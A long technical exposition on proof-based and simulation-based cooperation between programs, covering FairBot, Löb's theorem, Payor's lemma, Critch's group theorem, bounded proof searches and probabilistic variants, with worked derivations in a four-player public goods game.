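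Duclaux and colleagues list progress on Open Problems 3, 5, 6 and 9, but not on 4, 7 or 8. But they do supply one length estimate that a solution to Open Problem 7 would need, by bounding their proof expansion function e(ℓ) with a polynomial of degree 16. Proving this bound took 96,000 lines of Lean, more than half of the formalisation. The bound is far too loose for planning, since ℓ¹⁶ is about 7 × 10⁶⁸ for a proof of 20,000 characters. The true length may be much smaller, but nobody has shown how much smaller.

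### Simulation as an alternative

Cooper and colleagues regard simulation as more practical than proof, because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas another program can run the network. Oesterheld's 2019 program uses simulation for two players. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that ends when one of them cooperates immediately. If ε is 0.05, the chain has 19 simulations on average.

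This program rewards a contributor whose code is illegible, which FairBot can't do, but it also cooperates with a defector with probability ε, so it can be exploited. Critch and colleagues claim that proof can be more efficient than simulation if programs first try the statements that close the loop. There is no working implementation, so there are no running times to support that claim. However, simulating a program takes as long as running it, so simulating a FairBot includes the time its proof search takes.

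Groups are a problem for simulation too. With three players, each program has two others to simulate, and it does so with probability 1 − ε. As Cooper and colleagues note, each simulation therefore starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, "resulting in a hydra of simulations". If ε is 0.05, this is 1.9 new simulations for each old one. Let q be the probability that a program halts. It halts if it cooperates at once or if both of its simulations halt, so

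q = ε + (1 − ε)q².

For ε below one half, the relevant solution is q = ε/(1 − ε), which is only about 5 per cent when ε is 0.05. Three players are sure to halt only if ε is at least one half. By the same calculation, the minimum ε is two thirds for four players and 18/19 for twenty, so members of a large group would almost always contribute without checking the others.

One way around this is to simulate a single other player, chosen at random. It works in the four-player public goods game, as a short calculation shows. Suppose that three members do this and the fourth always keeps its money. Let c be the probability that one of the three contributes. It contributes if it does so at once, or if it picks one of the other two (probability 2/3) and that member contributes in the simulation, so

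c = ε + (1 − ε) × (2/3) × c.

With ε = 0.05, c is about 0.14. The defector ends with about 12 on average, compared with 20 for contributing.

In other games, a player has to know whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player example in which player 1 can punish either of the others. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have started it or been punishing player 3.

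In their repair, each program sets the depth of its simulations before it starts. The program reads a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. It then simulates all the players, itself included, but removes numbers from the start of the sequence it gives them, so their count is always lower than its own and every chain of simulations ends. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and the programs have to store and reuse results, because otherwise the expected running time is infinite for small ε. With storage, n players require only n different simulations at each level, which comes to an average of 76 in total for four players with ε = 0.05.

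The repair assumes that a program can control the random numbers its simulated opponents receive. In its strongest form, it also assumes that all players read the same random sequence. Simulation can then sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. Without a shared sequence, simulation-based programs cannot sustain some of these outcomes. But Cooper and colleagues prove that, in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action, their programs can still sustain every such outcome that needs no coordinated randomness. The public goods game has this form because each contribution lowers the contributor's payoff by 5 and raises each other player's by 5, whatever anyone else does. Four owners could therefore sustain universal contribution by simulation without a shared random sequence.

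## Payor's lemma and the group theorem of February 2023

Group FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, whose proof uses a sentence Ψ, meaning that everyone cooperates if Ψ is provable. In 2022, Critch and colleagues listed removing Ψ as their first open problem. They conjectured that Löb's theorem can be proved without it, using a proof that refers to itself as a whole. In February 2023, Critch avoided Ψ by changing the group members instead of the proof of Löb's theorem. In his post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*, the members look for a proof of a different statement, so a simpler result by James Payor is enough to make them cooperate.

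### The lemma and its six lines

Payor's lemma concerns any statement x. If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

In a second post, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch puts the premise into words by letting x stand for "everyone in the group cooperates". The formula □x → x then means that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. Critch calls a group with this property trustworthy. The property isn't automatic, since a verifier can have bugs and people can misjudge their own group. The formula □(□x → x) means that the group has verified its own trustworthiness, and the whole premise means that the group cooperates once it has verified this.

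PA proves each of these lines:

1. x → (□x → x), by ordinary logic. If x is true, it is true under any condition.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by necessitation and distributivity from line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the premise.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), by necessitation from line 4.
6. x, from lines 5 and 3.

As Critch puts it, line 4 shows that the group is trustworthy, and line 5 shows that the group can verify this, so the group cooperates in line 6.

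The proof uses only necessitation and distributivity. Löb's theorem also needs the third rule, □X → □□X, and the sentence Ψ. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, a post from November 2023, points out that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, meaning every logic whose □ obeys at least necessitation and distributivity. This has made the lemma attractive for agents with probabilistic beliefs.

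For PA itself, anything provable with the lemma is also provable with Löb's theorem. Lines 1 to 4 derive □x → x from Payor's premise, and □x → x is the premise of Löb's theorem.

The lemma also applies to outcomes that nobody wants. Let x be the statement that nobody contributes, and suppose that the members keep their money once they have verified □x → x. The same six-line proof then shows that nobody contributes. A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* warns that having the property □x → x for a bad x is "harmful fatalism".

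### The same result with worlds

A commenter on Critch's post proves the lemma with possible worlds, where □X is true at a world if X is true at every world visible from it. Suppose the premise holds at every world, but x is false at some world u. Then □(□x → x) is also false at u, so some world v, visible from u, makes □x true and x false. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning gives a world w, visible from v, where x is false. But □x is true at v, so x is true at w. This is a contradiction, so x is true at every world.

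Löb's theorem has the premise □x → x. If x is false at a world u, then □x is false at u, so x is false at some world visible from u, then at some world visible from that one, and so on forever. This is a contradiction only because the arrangements of worlds for provability logic have no infinite paths. The proof of Payor's lemma doesn't require this restriction, because it reaches a contradiction after two steps.

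Löb's theorem fails in a model with a single world that is accessible from itself, but Payor's lemma holds trivially. In this model, □x is true exactly when x is, so □x → x holds even if x is false. This makes □(□x → x) always true, so the premise of Payor's lemma, □(□x → x) → x, is equivalent to x.

### Three members, each with its own theory

Critch states his theorem for three agents and allows each to search for proofs in a different theory, as long as every theory includes PA. As before, Prov₁(X) means that member 1's theory proves X, and E says that every member contributes. Critch adds an operator for what all three theories prove:

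□_E X = Prov₁(X) ∧ Prov₂(X) ∧ Prov₃(X).

The subscript here is only a label and has nothing to do with the length of a proof. The theorem requires PA to prove three conditions:

- Prov₁(□_E E → E) → A₁
- Prov₂(□_E E → E) → A₂
- Prov₃(□_E E → E) → A₃

Each member contributes if it can prove, in its own theory, that if every member's theory proves E, then E is true. Critch describes this as checking that the group is trustworthy before joining it.

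To use Payor's lemma with □_E in place of □, one has to show that □_E obeys the two rules:

- Necessitation. If PA proves X, then so do all three theories, since they include PA. PA can check these proofs, so it proves □_E X.
- Distributivity. If all three theories prove X → Y and all three prove X, then each of them proves Y. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □_E(X → Y) → (□_E X → □_E Y).

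The rest is short. PA proves:

1. Prov₁(□_E E → E) ∧ Prov₂(□_E E → E) ∧ Prov₃(□_E E → E) → A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₃, by combining the three conditions.
2. □_E(□_E E → E) → E, which is line 1 rewritten with the definitions of □_E and E.
3. E, by Payor's lemma.

For n members there are n conditions, and nothing else changes.

The statements that all three theories prove also form a theory. Critch explains that if each member's theory adds finitely many axioms to PA, this joint theory adds just one: all of member 1's extra axioms are true, or all of member 2's are, or all of member 3's are. For the earlier pair of FairBots with contradictory axioms about PA's consistency, the joint axiom is "PA is consistent or PA is inconsistent", which is true by ordinary logic, so the joint theory is PA. The Löb proof for members with different theories had to assume a suitable common core, whereas Critch's definition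 constructs the largest one.

### Six lines against eighteen

Critch says his approach shortens the proof of group cooperation by about a factor of three, from about 18 lines of logic to about 6. The 6 lines prove Payor's lemma and don't include the lines about the group. The 18 lines are for an approach that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

The gap is smaller if one counts the same things in both proofs. The proof of Löb's theorem given earlier has ten lines, including its premise, and the proof of Payor's lemma has six. Critch's proof of Löb's theorem in *Löb's Lemma* is about as long as the earlier one, with four lines that don't use the theorem's premise and six more that finish the proof.

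For a group of three FairBots, the earlier derivation takes seven lines to reach □E → E, and the proof of Löb's theorem adds nine, for a total of 16. Critch's proof has eight lines if his three conditions are counted as one, as the three FairBots' rules were. Five of the 16 lines only turn a proof of E into proofs about each member's partners, so 11 would be enough if the members looked for a proof of E itself.

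Switching to Payor's lemma does not shorten the proofs if Löb's theorem is already assumed. In that case, Levine's proof for two FairBots has only two steps, and the proof for a group is hardly longer.

A line of logic can also stand for a very long text in PA. Suppose proving the premise from the members' source code takes N characters. The proof of Payor's lemma uses this proof and then shows inside PA that it is a proof, which takes up to about e(N) characters, where e is the proof expansion function. The proof of Löb's theorem also does both, so each comes to about N + e(N) characters. By this estimate, derived here, the lemma saves only the text about Ψ.

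The greater advantage is that the proof is easier to understand, because every line is about what the members do or can prove.

Payor himself came to doubt that his method was so different. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, from March 2023, he describes five related designs and then remarks that "the core mechanism really does echo Löb's theorem". He shows this by proving Löb's theorem with the same method:

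1. Assume □E → E, and take a statement X for which PA proves X ↔ □(X → E).
2. X → □X, by the third rule, because X is equivalent to a claim that something is provable.
3. X → □E. If X is true, PA proves both X and X → E, so it proves E.
4. X → E, from line 3 and the assumption.
5. □(X → E), by necessitation, and therefore X.
6. E, from lines 4 and 5.

This proof replaces Ψ with X, but it still needs a self-referring sentence and the third rule. Payor's lemma needs neither because its premise is stronger.

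### Contributing because no proof exists

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. So if a member could prove that E has no proof, it would prove □E → E and contribute. A comment on Critch's post describes the member's reasoning in this case as "the hypothetical is moot, and I cooperate anyway". Another reader called this a "selfless and self-destructive property" and asked why an agent would ever adopt it.

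Payor replies that the case never arises, because by Löb's theorem PA cannot prove that a statement is unprovable. He admits that the construction may work only because "two different weirdnesses are canceling each other out". One is that an implication with a false premise counts as true, and the other is this limit on what PA can prove.

His reply can be made more exact when all members search in the same theory. Line 2 of the lemma's proof says that □E → □(□E → E). The converse, □(□E → E) → □E, is the axiom that provability logic adds for Löb's theorem. *Comparing Payor & Löb* combines the two into an equivalence. A member that contributes exactly when it proves □E → E therefore contributes exactly when E is provable:

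A_i ↔ □E.

A group FairBot has the rule A_i ↔ □O_i, where O_i says that all members other than i contribute. These two rules are also equivalent, as the following derivation shows. If E is provable, then so is O_i, so only the converse needs an argument, once for each rule:

- Suppose member i is a group FairBot and O_i is provable. Then PA can prove that O_i is provable, and therefore that member i contributes. Together with O_i, this proves E.
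- Suppose member i has the rule A_i ↔ □E and O_i is provable. PA proves □E → A_i from the rule. Together with O_i, this gives □E → E, and by Löb's theorem E is provable.

Replacing a group FairBot with a member that follows Critch's rule therefore does not change the behaviour in any group. The two kinds of member can also cooperate in the same group.

A group FairBot's rule protects it from defectors directly, but proving that a whole group of FairBots cooperates requires Löb's theorem. With Critch's rule, cooperation follows from Payor's lemma, but protection against defectors requires Löb's theorem. Without that theorem, nothing would rule out a member proving that E has no proof.

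A two-player rule of Payor's avoids Löb's theorem in both halves. Let A stand for "the first program cooperates" and B for "the second program cooperates". The first program's rule is

A ↔ □(□A → B).

It cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent would cooperate if its own cooperation were provable. Payor proves that nobody can exploit it:

1. A → □A, by the third rule, because A is equivalent to a claim that something is provable.
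2. A → □□A, by the third rule again.
3. A → (□□A → □B), from the program's rule by distributivity.
4. A → □B, from lines 2 and 3.

So the program cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and if PA is sound, the opponent does cooperate. Payor adds that □B → A also holds, which makes the rule equivalent to FairBot's.

### A defector with a weaker theory

Payor's reply assumes that a member searches in the same theory that □E is about. In Critch's theorem the two theories can differ, because the member searches in its own theory for a proof about the joint operator □_E. The following example, derived here, shows that this difference can cost the members money.

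In the four-player public goods game, three owners submit programs that contribute exactly when PA+1 proves □_E E → E. The fourth owner declares PA as their theory and submits a program that always keeps its money. A statement then has a proof in all four theories exactly when PA proves it, so □_E is PA's □. PA proves from the fourth program's code that it keeps its money, and therefore that E is false. This makes □_E E → E equivalent to "PA does not prove E", which is equivalent to "PA is consistent", an axiom of PA+1. All three programs find the proof and contribute, and they end with 15 each while the defector ends with 25.

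The chain of worlds gives the same answer. PA+1 disregards world 0, the only world where □_E E → E is false:

| World | □_E E | □_E E → E | Three members searching in PA | Three members searching in PA+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | contribute | contribute |
| 1 | false | true | keep | contribute |
| 2 and above | false | true | keep | contribute |

All the theories in this example are sound, and the three owners have the stronger one. Critch's theorem is still correct, because it only covers when members contribute, not when they refuse. But his conditions alone don't give a safe rule for groups with different theories.

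One remedy is to contribute only if every member's theory proves □_E E → E, which changes the rule to

A_i ↔ □_E(□_E E → E).

Payor's lemma still applies, so a group whose members all follow this rule cooperates. Löb's theorem also holds for □_E, because □_E obeys the third rule and has sentences like Ψ. The members' rule is therefore equivalent to A_i ↔ □_E E. A member then contributes only if every theory proves E, and if even one of those theories is sound, E is true. However, each member has to search in the others' theories as well as its own.

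### Long searches and short searches

Limits on proof length create the same problem, even if everyone uses PA. In replying to readers, Payor notes that a theory can rule out proofs up to a limited size. Suppose that a member contributes exactly when it finds a proof, of at most m characters, of

"if E has a proof of at most k characters, then E".

Here m is the outer bound and k is the inner bound. If one member of the group is a defector, E is false, and the quoted statement amounts to "E has no proof of at most k characters", which is true. The failure of a bounded search can always be proved by a long enough search, so if m is large enough, the member will find a proof of the statement and contribute even though the defector does not.

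The proof can be much shorter than that. Suppose four programs each have 10,000 characters and the inner bound is 1,000. E quotes all four programs, so it has over 40,000 characters. In a system where a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, such as that of Duclaux and colleagues, E can't have a proof within the inner bound, and PA can prove this by counting characters. Three members with an outer bound of a million would probably find that proof and then contribute regardless of what the fourth program did.

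For large inner bounds, nobody knows how long the outer search must be before this happens, because the length of the shortest proof that a search fails is an open question. If that proof can be about as long as the search's own limit, even equal bounds could be unsafe.

When a reader asked about a bounded version of the lemma, Critch gave a tentative one and said he hadn't yet written out the calculations precisely. In this version, if there is a short proof that x is equivalent to the statement "there is a long proof that if x has a short proof, then x", then x has a proof of medium length. The long search is outside and the short one inside, which is the arrangement a defector can exploit.

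The lemma's proof explains this choice. Line 2 turns a proof of x into a slightly longer proof of □x → x, so the outer search has to be long enough to find the longer proof. The lemma therefore requires an outer bound above the inner one, while safety requires the opposite.

An inner bound far enough above the outer one does make the group rule safe. The argument, again derived here, is the proof of Löb's theorem with lengths added:

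1. Suppose that a member finds a proof, of at most m characters, that E is true if E has a proof of at most k characters.
2. Choose a number g slightly larger than m, and let Ψ be equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof of at most g characters, then E".
3. A proof of Ψ with at most g characters would lead to a proof of E with about g + e(g) characters.
4. If k is at least that large, lines 1 and 3 show that if Ψ has a proof of at most g characters, then E. This is what Ψ says, and proving it takes only slightly more than m characters.
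5. Ψ therefore has a proof of at most g characters, so E follows and is provable. By soundness, everyone contributes.

If checking a proof takes ten times its length, k must be about eleven times m, plus some overhead. But Payor's lemma no longer proves that the group cooperates, because its line 2 needs the larger outer bound. The proof has to use the parametric bounded Löb theorem instead, which covers this case.

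### A bound that grows with the search

Payor suggests a two-player program that escapes this conflict by searching in stages. At stage i it looks for a proof, of at most i characters, of

"if my cooperation has a proof of at most i + C characters, my opponent cooperates",

where C is a constant. It cooperates as soon as it finds such a proof, and it defects if it reaches its overall bound without one. At every stage, the inner bound is larger than the outer one.

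The larger inner bound makes the program safe. The program can't cooperate merely because the "if" part is false, since finding the proof makes that part true. Suppose the program finds a proof at stage i. It then cooperates, and anyone can prove that it does by presenting the i-character proof and checking it, which Payor takes to need only C more characters. The program's cooperation therefore has a proof of at most i + C characters, so by the statement the program has just proved, its opponent cooperates.

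Payor seems to underestimate the length of proof needed. By Critch's estimates, checking a proof of i characters takes up to e(i) characters, so the inner bound should be e(i) + C. If e(i) is 10i and C is 5,000, a program at stage 2,000 should use an inner bound of 25,000, not 7,000. With that change, the safety argument works.

Payor claims that two such programs cooperate if both overall bounds are large enough, and that otherwise both defect. He also claims that his program can cooperate with a bounded FairBot. If the FairBot's bound is above the inner bound at some early stage, its code implies that it cooperates whenever Payor's program has a proof of cooperation within that inner bound. Payor's program finds the short proof of this and cooperates, and the FairBot then finds the proof that Payor's program cooperates.

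Suppose there are two of Payor's programs, and there is a proof that the first cooperates. One more step turns this into a proof of "if the second program's cooperation is provable, the first cooperates". The second program searches for this proof and finds it at a stage slightly higher than the length of the original proof. So the overall bound has to exceed the inner bound of an early stage, but at each stage the inner bound can still exceed the outer one. Payor thinks his program still breaks the loop "rather aggressively", because it assumes that its cooperation is provable in every context. He thinks a weaker assumption might allow more cooperation.

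Searching in stages also works for Critch's group condition, although no source seems to say so. Let h(i) be an inner bound large enough for the safety argument with Ψ, or about 11i if checking takes ten times a proof's length. At stage i, each member looks for a proof, of at most i characters, of "if E has a proof of at most h(i) characters, then E". Take some fixed stage s:

1. Suppose that E has a proof of at most h(s) characters.
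2. One more step turns it into a proof of the statement that the members look for at a stage slightly above h(s).
3. If every member's overall bound is above that stage, they all find the proof and contribute, so E is true.
4. Lines 1 to 3 are themselves a proof of the statement for stage s. If this proof has at most s characters, all members find it by stage s and contribute.

The proof in line 4 has to derive the members' rules from their source code. If that proof takes 20,000 characters, s can be 20,000, and overall bounds a little above 220,000 are enough. The group's cooperation then follows without Ψ, but the members' protection against a defector still depends on Ψ.

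## Separate checks or one trusted process: designs from March 2023 to 2026

In Critch's group theorem, all members look for a proof of the same statement about the whole group. A month later, in March 2023, Payor described five constructions that divide the work differently. Three are for pairs of programs and two are for groups. Here A means that the first program cooperates, and B and C mean the same for the second and third.

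### Three constructions for two programs

In the simplest construction, the first program cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its partner's, so A ↔ □(A → B). The partner cooperates if it finds a proof that the first program does, so □A → B. PA proves A → □A, because A is equivalent to a claim that something is provable. Combined with □A → B, this gives A → B, which is what the first program needs to prove. It therefore cooperates, and so does its partner.

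Payor saw that A → □A holds only if the first program never cooperates for some other, illegible reason. He was trying to do without Löb's theorem, which would remove this flaw because a proof of A ∧ B would be enough for both programs to cooperate, whatever other reasons the first one has.

He therefore made the first program look for a proof of □A → B instead, meaning "if my cooperation is provable, my partner cooperates". This is the partner's rule, so PA proves it at once. Payor calls this the cleanest construction he knows for two agents.

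The third construction moves the self-reference into a separate statement X that satisfies X ↔ □(X → B), where B means that the partner cooperates. The first program cooperates if X is provable, and the partner cooperates if the first program provably cooperates. X, which Payor calls a loop-cutter, works like a mechanism that activates if it can verify that activating will make the partner cooperate.

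### Every member checks the others

For three members, Payor gives each one the improved rule from the two-player case:

- □(□A → (B ∧ C)) → A
- □(□B → (A ∧ C)) → B
- □(□C → (A ∧ B)) → C

Each member asks whether the other two would contribute if they could prove that it does. Payor sketches a proof by induction that removes one member at a time. If C's contribution is provable, A and B only have to worry about each other, and two such members cooperate. Written out in full, PA proves:

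1. □C → (□(□A → B) → A). If C is provable, a proof of "□A → B" becomes a proof of "□A → (B ∧ C)", and A's rule applies.
2. □C → (□(□B → A) → B), by the same steps with B's rule.
3. □C → (□B → A). A proof of B is also a proof of "□A → B" with one more step, so line 1 gives A.
4. □C → □(□B → A), from line 3.
5. □C → B, from lines 4 and 2.
6. □C → □B, from line 5.
7. □C → A, from lines 6 and 3.
8. □C → (A ∧ B), from lines 5 and 7.
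9. □(□C → (A ∧ B)), by necessitation.
10. C, by C's rule.
11. A ∧ B, from line 8, since line 10 makes C provable.

Lines 4 and 6 need the third rule for □, which is □C → □□C. Necessitation and distributivity turn line 3 into □□C → □(□B → A), and with the third rule PA then proves □C → □(□B → A).

With a fourth member, D, one first assumes □D and repeats the argument for the other three under it. This shows that the three contribute if D's contribution is provable, so D contributes, and then they do too. Each further member adds another nested assumption. Critch had mentioned what seems to be the same strategy in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*, warning that its proof takes "a lot more nesting", with A thinking about what B thinks about what C thinks.

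Avoiding Löb's theorem requires the nesting. Let E be the statement that everyone contributes. A proof of E yields a proof of B ∧ C, and therefore of □A → (B ∧ C), so □E implies A. By the same reasoning, □E implies B and C. Therefore □E implies E, and Löb's theorem gives E without any nesting.

### One process for the whole group

Payor's other group design gives the checking to a single process X that everyone relies on. Its rule is

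X ↔ □(□X → E),

so X activates exactly when it finds a proof that everyone contributes if its activation is provable. Each member contributes if it finds a proof that X activates. PA proves:

1. □X → E, by combining the members' rules.
2. □(□X → E), by necessitation.
3. X, by X's own rule.
4. □X, by necessitation.
5. E, from lines 1 and 4.

The proof has five lines for any number of members, although line 1 combines more rules in a larger group. It uses only necessitation and ordinary logic. Payor calls this the cleanest way he knows to handle a group.

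### Illegible members and faulty processes

From here on, we assume that members contribute only when they find the proof they seek. The table compares the two designs for n members.

| | Every member checks | One process checks |
|---|---|---|
| What a member must prove | the others contribute if its own contribution is provable | X activates |
| Checks of the whole group | n | 1 |
| Nested assumptions in the proof | n − 1 | none |
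| One member is illegible | the other members keep their money | the other members keep their money |
| X activates when it shouldn't | (there is no X) | the other members contribute anyway |

Neither design helps with an illegible member. Members who check separately behave exactly like group FairBots, because Payor's two-player argument that his rule is equivalent to FairBot's still works when B stands for "all the others contribute". Under the design with one trusted process, a single member whose contribution PA can't prove keeps X from activating. An illegible contributor then contributes alone and ends with a payoff of 5 in the four-player public goods game.

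The designs differ when X is faulty. Suppose the fourth owner gains control of X, makes it activate unconditionally, and submits a program that keeps its money. The other three programs prove that X activates, so they contribute. Their owners end with 15 each, and the fourth owner ends with 25, 5 more than it would get by cooperating honestly. If X instead never activates, everyone ends with 10.

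Members can protect themselves by auditing X, as the following derivation shows. Let each member contribute exactly when it finds a proof of X and a proof of X → E. Together these amount to a proof of E, so a member with a sound theory contributes only if everyone does. The members still cooperate when X follows its proper rule:

1. X → □E. This is Payor's two-player safety argument again, with X in place of A and E in place of B.
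2. □E → E. A proof of E gives a proof of X → E. It also gives X a proof of □X → E, so X activates, and the third rule makes its activation provable. All members therefore contribute.
3. X → E, from lines 1 and 2, and so □(X → E).
4. □X → E, from line 3 and the members' new rule.
5. X and then E, as in the original five lines.

With an audit, every member again has to verify a claim about the whole group. They could share one proof of that claim, just as they share certificates instead of running separate proof searches.

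Payor doesn't clearly prefer either design. He likes the simpler logic of the single process but thinks it is prone to manipulation, and to other problems when nobody verifies things reliably. For groups of people, he suggests a mixture in which everyone builds trust with other members, and one or a few leaders whom the group can read and trust make the final choice once the group is on board. If you think your friend Bob verifies things well, his opinion of the group is some evidence for you.

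He says anyone who finds that a leader isn't legible to everyone, or that some members can't verify what they need to, should raise the alarm. If a group can't establish that it is trustworthy, he thinks it may have to dissolve and reorganise into structures that can.

In the public goods game, if the three legible members reorganise without the illegible fourth, they gain 5 each whether or not the fourth contributes. But the fourth owner then no longer has a reason to contribute.

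### Payor's doubts

Payor had hoped that his constructions would generalise to settings where Löb's theorem fails. But his derivation of Löb's theorem, given earlier, uses the same loop-cutter as his third construction. After finding that derivation, he wrote that his explanation of why the constructions were different no longer held and that he was confused.

In the group design, X is a program the owners build, rather than a sentence the logician constructs for the proof, as in that derivation. This makes the cooperation easier to follow, but the underlying logic isn't new. Payor later added a note saying that further results had persuaded him there was something better founded about his constructions after all, though he had no good explanation.

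### How many imagined players a proof needs

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a March 2026 post, gives a partial account using possible worlds. It takes the two-player rule A ↔ □(□A → B), which it calls the Payorian FairBot, and works out what would have to be true if two of these agents failed to cooperate.

Suppose A defects. Then A's search fails, so at some visible world A's cooperation is provable but B defects. Since B defects there, B's search fails, so at some world visible from that one, B's cooperation is provable but A defects. This is a contradiction, because A's cooperation was provable at the previous world, so A cooperates at every world visible from it.

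The contradiction appears at the second level of imagination, which the post's author felt matched how people think about each other. An earlier attempt with ordinary FairBots, which used the self-referring sentence from Löb's proof, had needed four levels.

The post covers only two players. For three members who check separately, the same method gives three levels, as can be derived here. Suppose A keeps its money:

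1. At some visible world, A's contribution is provable and another member, say B, keeps its money.
2. At some world visible from that one, B's contribution is provable and A or C keeps its money. It must be C, since A's contribution was provable at level 1.
3. At some world visible from that one, C's contribution is provable and A or B keeps its money. But A's contribution was provable at level 1 and B's at level 2, so both contribute.

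Each new level rules out one more member, so n members need n levels. Under the single-process design, two levels are enough for a group of any size. If a member keeps its money, X fails to activate at some visible world. At a world visible from that one, X's activation is provable but some member keeps its money, which the members' rules forbid.

Level 3 assumes that the world there is visible from level 1, and this is what the third rule for □ guarantees. Without that rule, three members who check separately can fail to cooperate. Consider three worlds in a circle, each of which has access only to the next:

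| World | Visible world | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | contributes | keeps | contributes |
| 2 | 3 | contributes | contributes | keeps |
| 3 | 1 | keeps | contributes | contributes |

All three rules hold at every world. For example, A keeps its money at world 3 because at world 1, the only world visible from there, A's contribution is provable and B keeps its money. PA satisfies the third rule, so this can't happen to programs that search for proofs in PA. But the example supports Payor's sense that some of his constructions have better foundations, because his improved two-player design and the single process rely on weaker assumptions about □ than Löb's theorem does. Separate checks in a group of three also need the third rule.

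### One FairBot or several

The later post *Is there only one FairBot?* uses the uniqueness of fixed points to confirm that the Payorian FairBot always acts like the original. It also raises the question of whether every program of this kind that is unexploitable and cooperates with a copy of itself is equivalent to FairBot.

A commenter gives a counterexample, the program A ↔ □□B, which cooperates if it is provable that B provably cooperates. PrudentBot, the 2014 program that exploits CooperateBot, cooperates with FairBot but defects against the commenter's program, because PA+1 can't prove that the commenter's program defects against DefectBot.

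Members who wait for X are a group version of this counterexample. X activates exactly when E is provable, so a member who needs a proof of X has the rule A ↔ □□E. If one member always defects, outsiders can prove in PA+1 that a group FairBot keeps its money, but because of the extra □, they need the stronger theory PA+2 to prove the same about a member who waits for X.

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (August 2026) explains Payor's rule in everyday words. One player betrays another by defecting even though the other provably cooperates. A fair player defects exactly when it can't rule out that its opponent will betray it. A fair player therefore never betrays anyone, because it cooperates with any opponent who provably cooperates. Two fair players can work this out about each other, so both cooperate. The argument needs Löb's theorem only to prove that this kind of fairness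 is the same as FairBot's.

This argument fails with three members. If C is a defector, B can be fair and still keep its money when A provably contributes. A therefore can't conclude from B's fairness alone that B won't betray it, and has to reason about what B can prove about C. Payor's induction supplies that step.

### Agents that exploit unconditional cooperators

Readers of the March 2026 post tried to adapt Payor's rule to make programs that, like PrudentBot, defect against CooperateBot. One commenter proposed SharkBot, a version of the Payorian FairBot that cooperates only if there is also no proof that it provably defects while its opponent cooperates. The commenter was "pretty sure" that SharkBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

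If "provable" means provable in PA, it does neither. Payor warned in reply that a condition about the absence of proofs would cause trouble, and the chain of worlds, applied here, shows how much:

| World | SharkBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | defects | cooperates |
| 1 | defects | defects |
| 2 and above | cooperates | defects |

SharkBot defects against CooperateBot, as intended, but it also defects against its own copy. When it cooperates, it does so because a proof is missing, and FairBot can't prove that the proof is missing. In a group with three FairBots, SharkBot would therefore be the only contributor and end with 5.

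The post's author suggested a different program, a Payorian PrudentBot that cooperates if it can prove both "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and "if I provably defect, my opponent defects". They then found that proving that this program cooperates with a FairBot would require assuming consistency inside the imagined world, and thought this seemed fatal.

This obstacle makes the program defect against every opponent. The opponent can't both cooperate and defect, so the two statements together imply that PA doesn't prove both that the program cooperates and that it defects. That would mean PA is consistent, which PA can't prove, so the program never finds proofs of both statements. One such member would stop a whole group of FairBots from cooperating. Moving the second search to PA+1 removes the obstacle, but the program then cooperates with CooperateBot too and loses the advantage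 it was designed to have.

Payor's own proposal compares proof lengths. The program searches longer and longer proofs for a way to get its opponent to cooperate. If it first finds a proof of mutual cooperation, it spends a limited extra budget looking for a proof that it could defect and still have the opponent cooperate, and it cooperates if it finds none. The limit on this budget determines how far an opponent has to search to check that the program won't switch to defecting. Payor said that he hadn't properly vetted the idea and that it could easily break. Nobody seems to have proved anything about it for two players or for a group.

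## Cooperation on probable rather than proved belief, 2022–2025

The programs described so far cooperate only if they find a proof of what the others will do, and then they cooperate with certainty. People who hear about these results often ask whether they depend on the rigidity of logic. Critch and colleagues answer that, roughly speaking, they don't, and offer a randomized version of FairBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. Otherwise it defects.

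Two copies of this program find the proof for the same reason that two ordinary FairBots do. If there is a short enough proof that each copy cooperates with probability at least q, both copies find it and each then cooperates with probability q, which makes the proved statement true. By the bounded Löb theorem, the proof exists once the proof bound is large enough. Each copy defects with probability 1 − q, so the probability that at least one defects is at most 2(1 − q), and both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. If their random numbers are independent, both cooperate with probability q². For q = 0.99, 2q − 1 and q² are both about 0.98.

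The program provides exactly what it requires of its opponent. If it required 0.99 but provided only 0.98, its copy would fall short of the requirement and both would defect.

### A separate proof about each member

Critch and colleagues treat two players, so the group versions here are new derivations. A member could require a separate proof about each of the others, or one proof about all of them together. These requirements are equivalent for an ordinary group FairBot, because proofs of A₂ and A₃ combine into a proof of A₂ ∧ A₃. They can differ when members rely on probabilities, because A₂ ∧ A₃ can be less probable than either A₂ or A₃ alone.

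Take separate proofs first. Let S be the statement that every member contributes with probability at least q.

1. If S is provable, then for each member it is provable that this member contributes with probability at least q.
2. Every member therefore finds all the proofs it needs and contributes with probability q.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The members' theory can prove this from their source code, and by Löb's theorem it proves S.

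Each of the n members keeps its money with probability 1 − q, so all n contribute with probability at least 1 − n(1 − q). With independent random numbers, the probability is qⁿ. For q = 0.99:

| Members | All contribute, guaranteed minimum | All contribute, independent random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | no guarantee | 0.37 |

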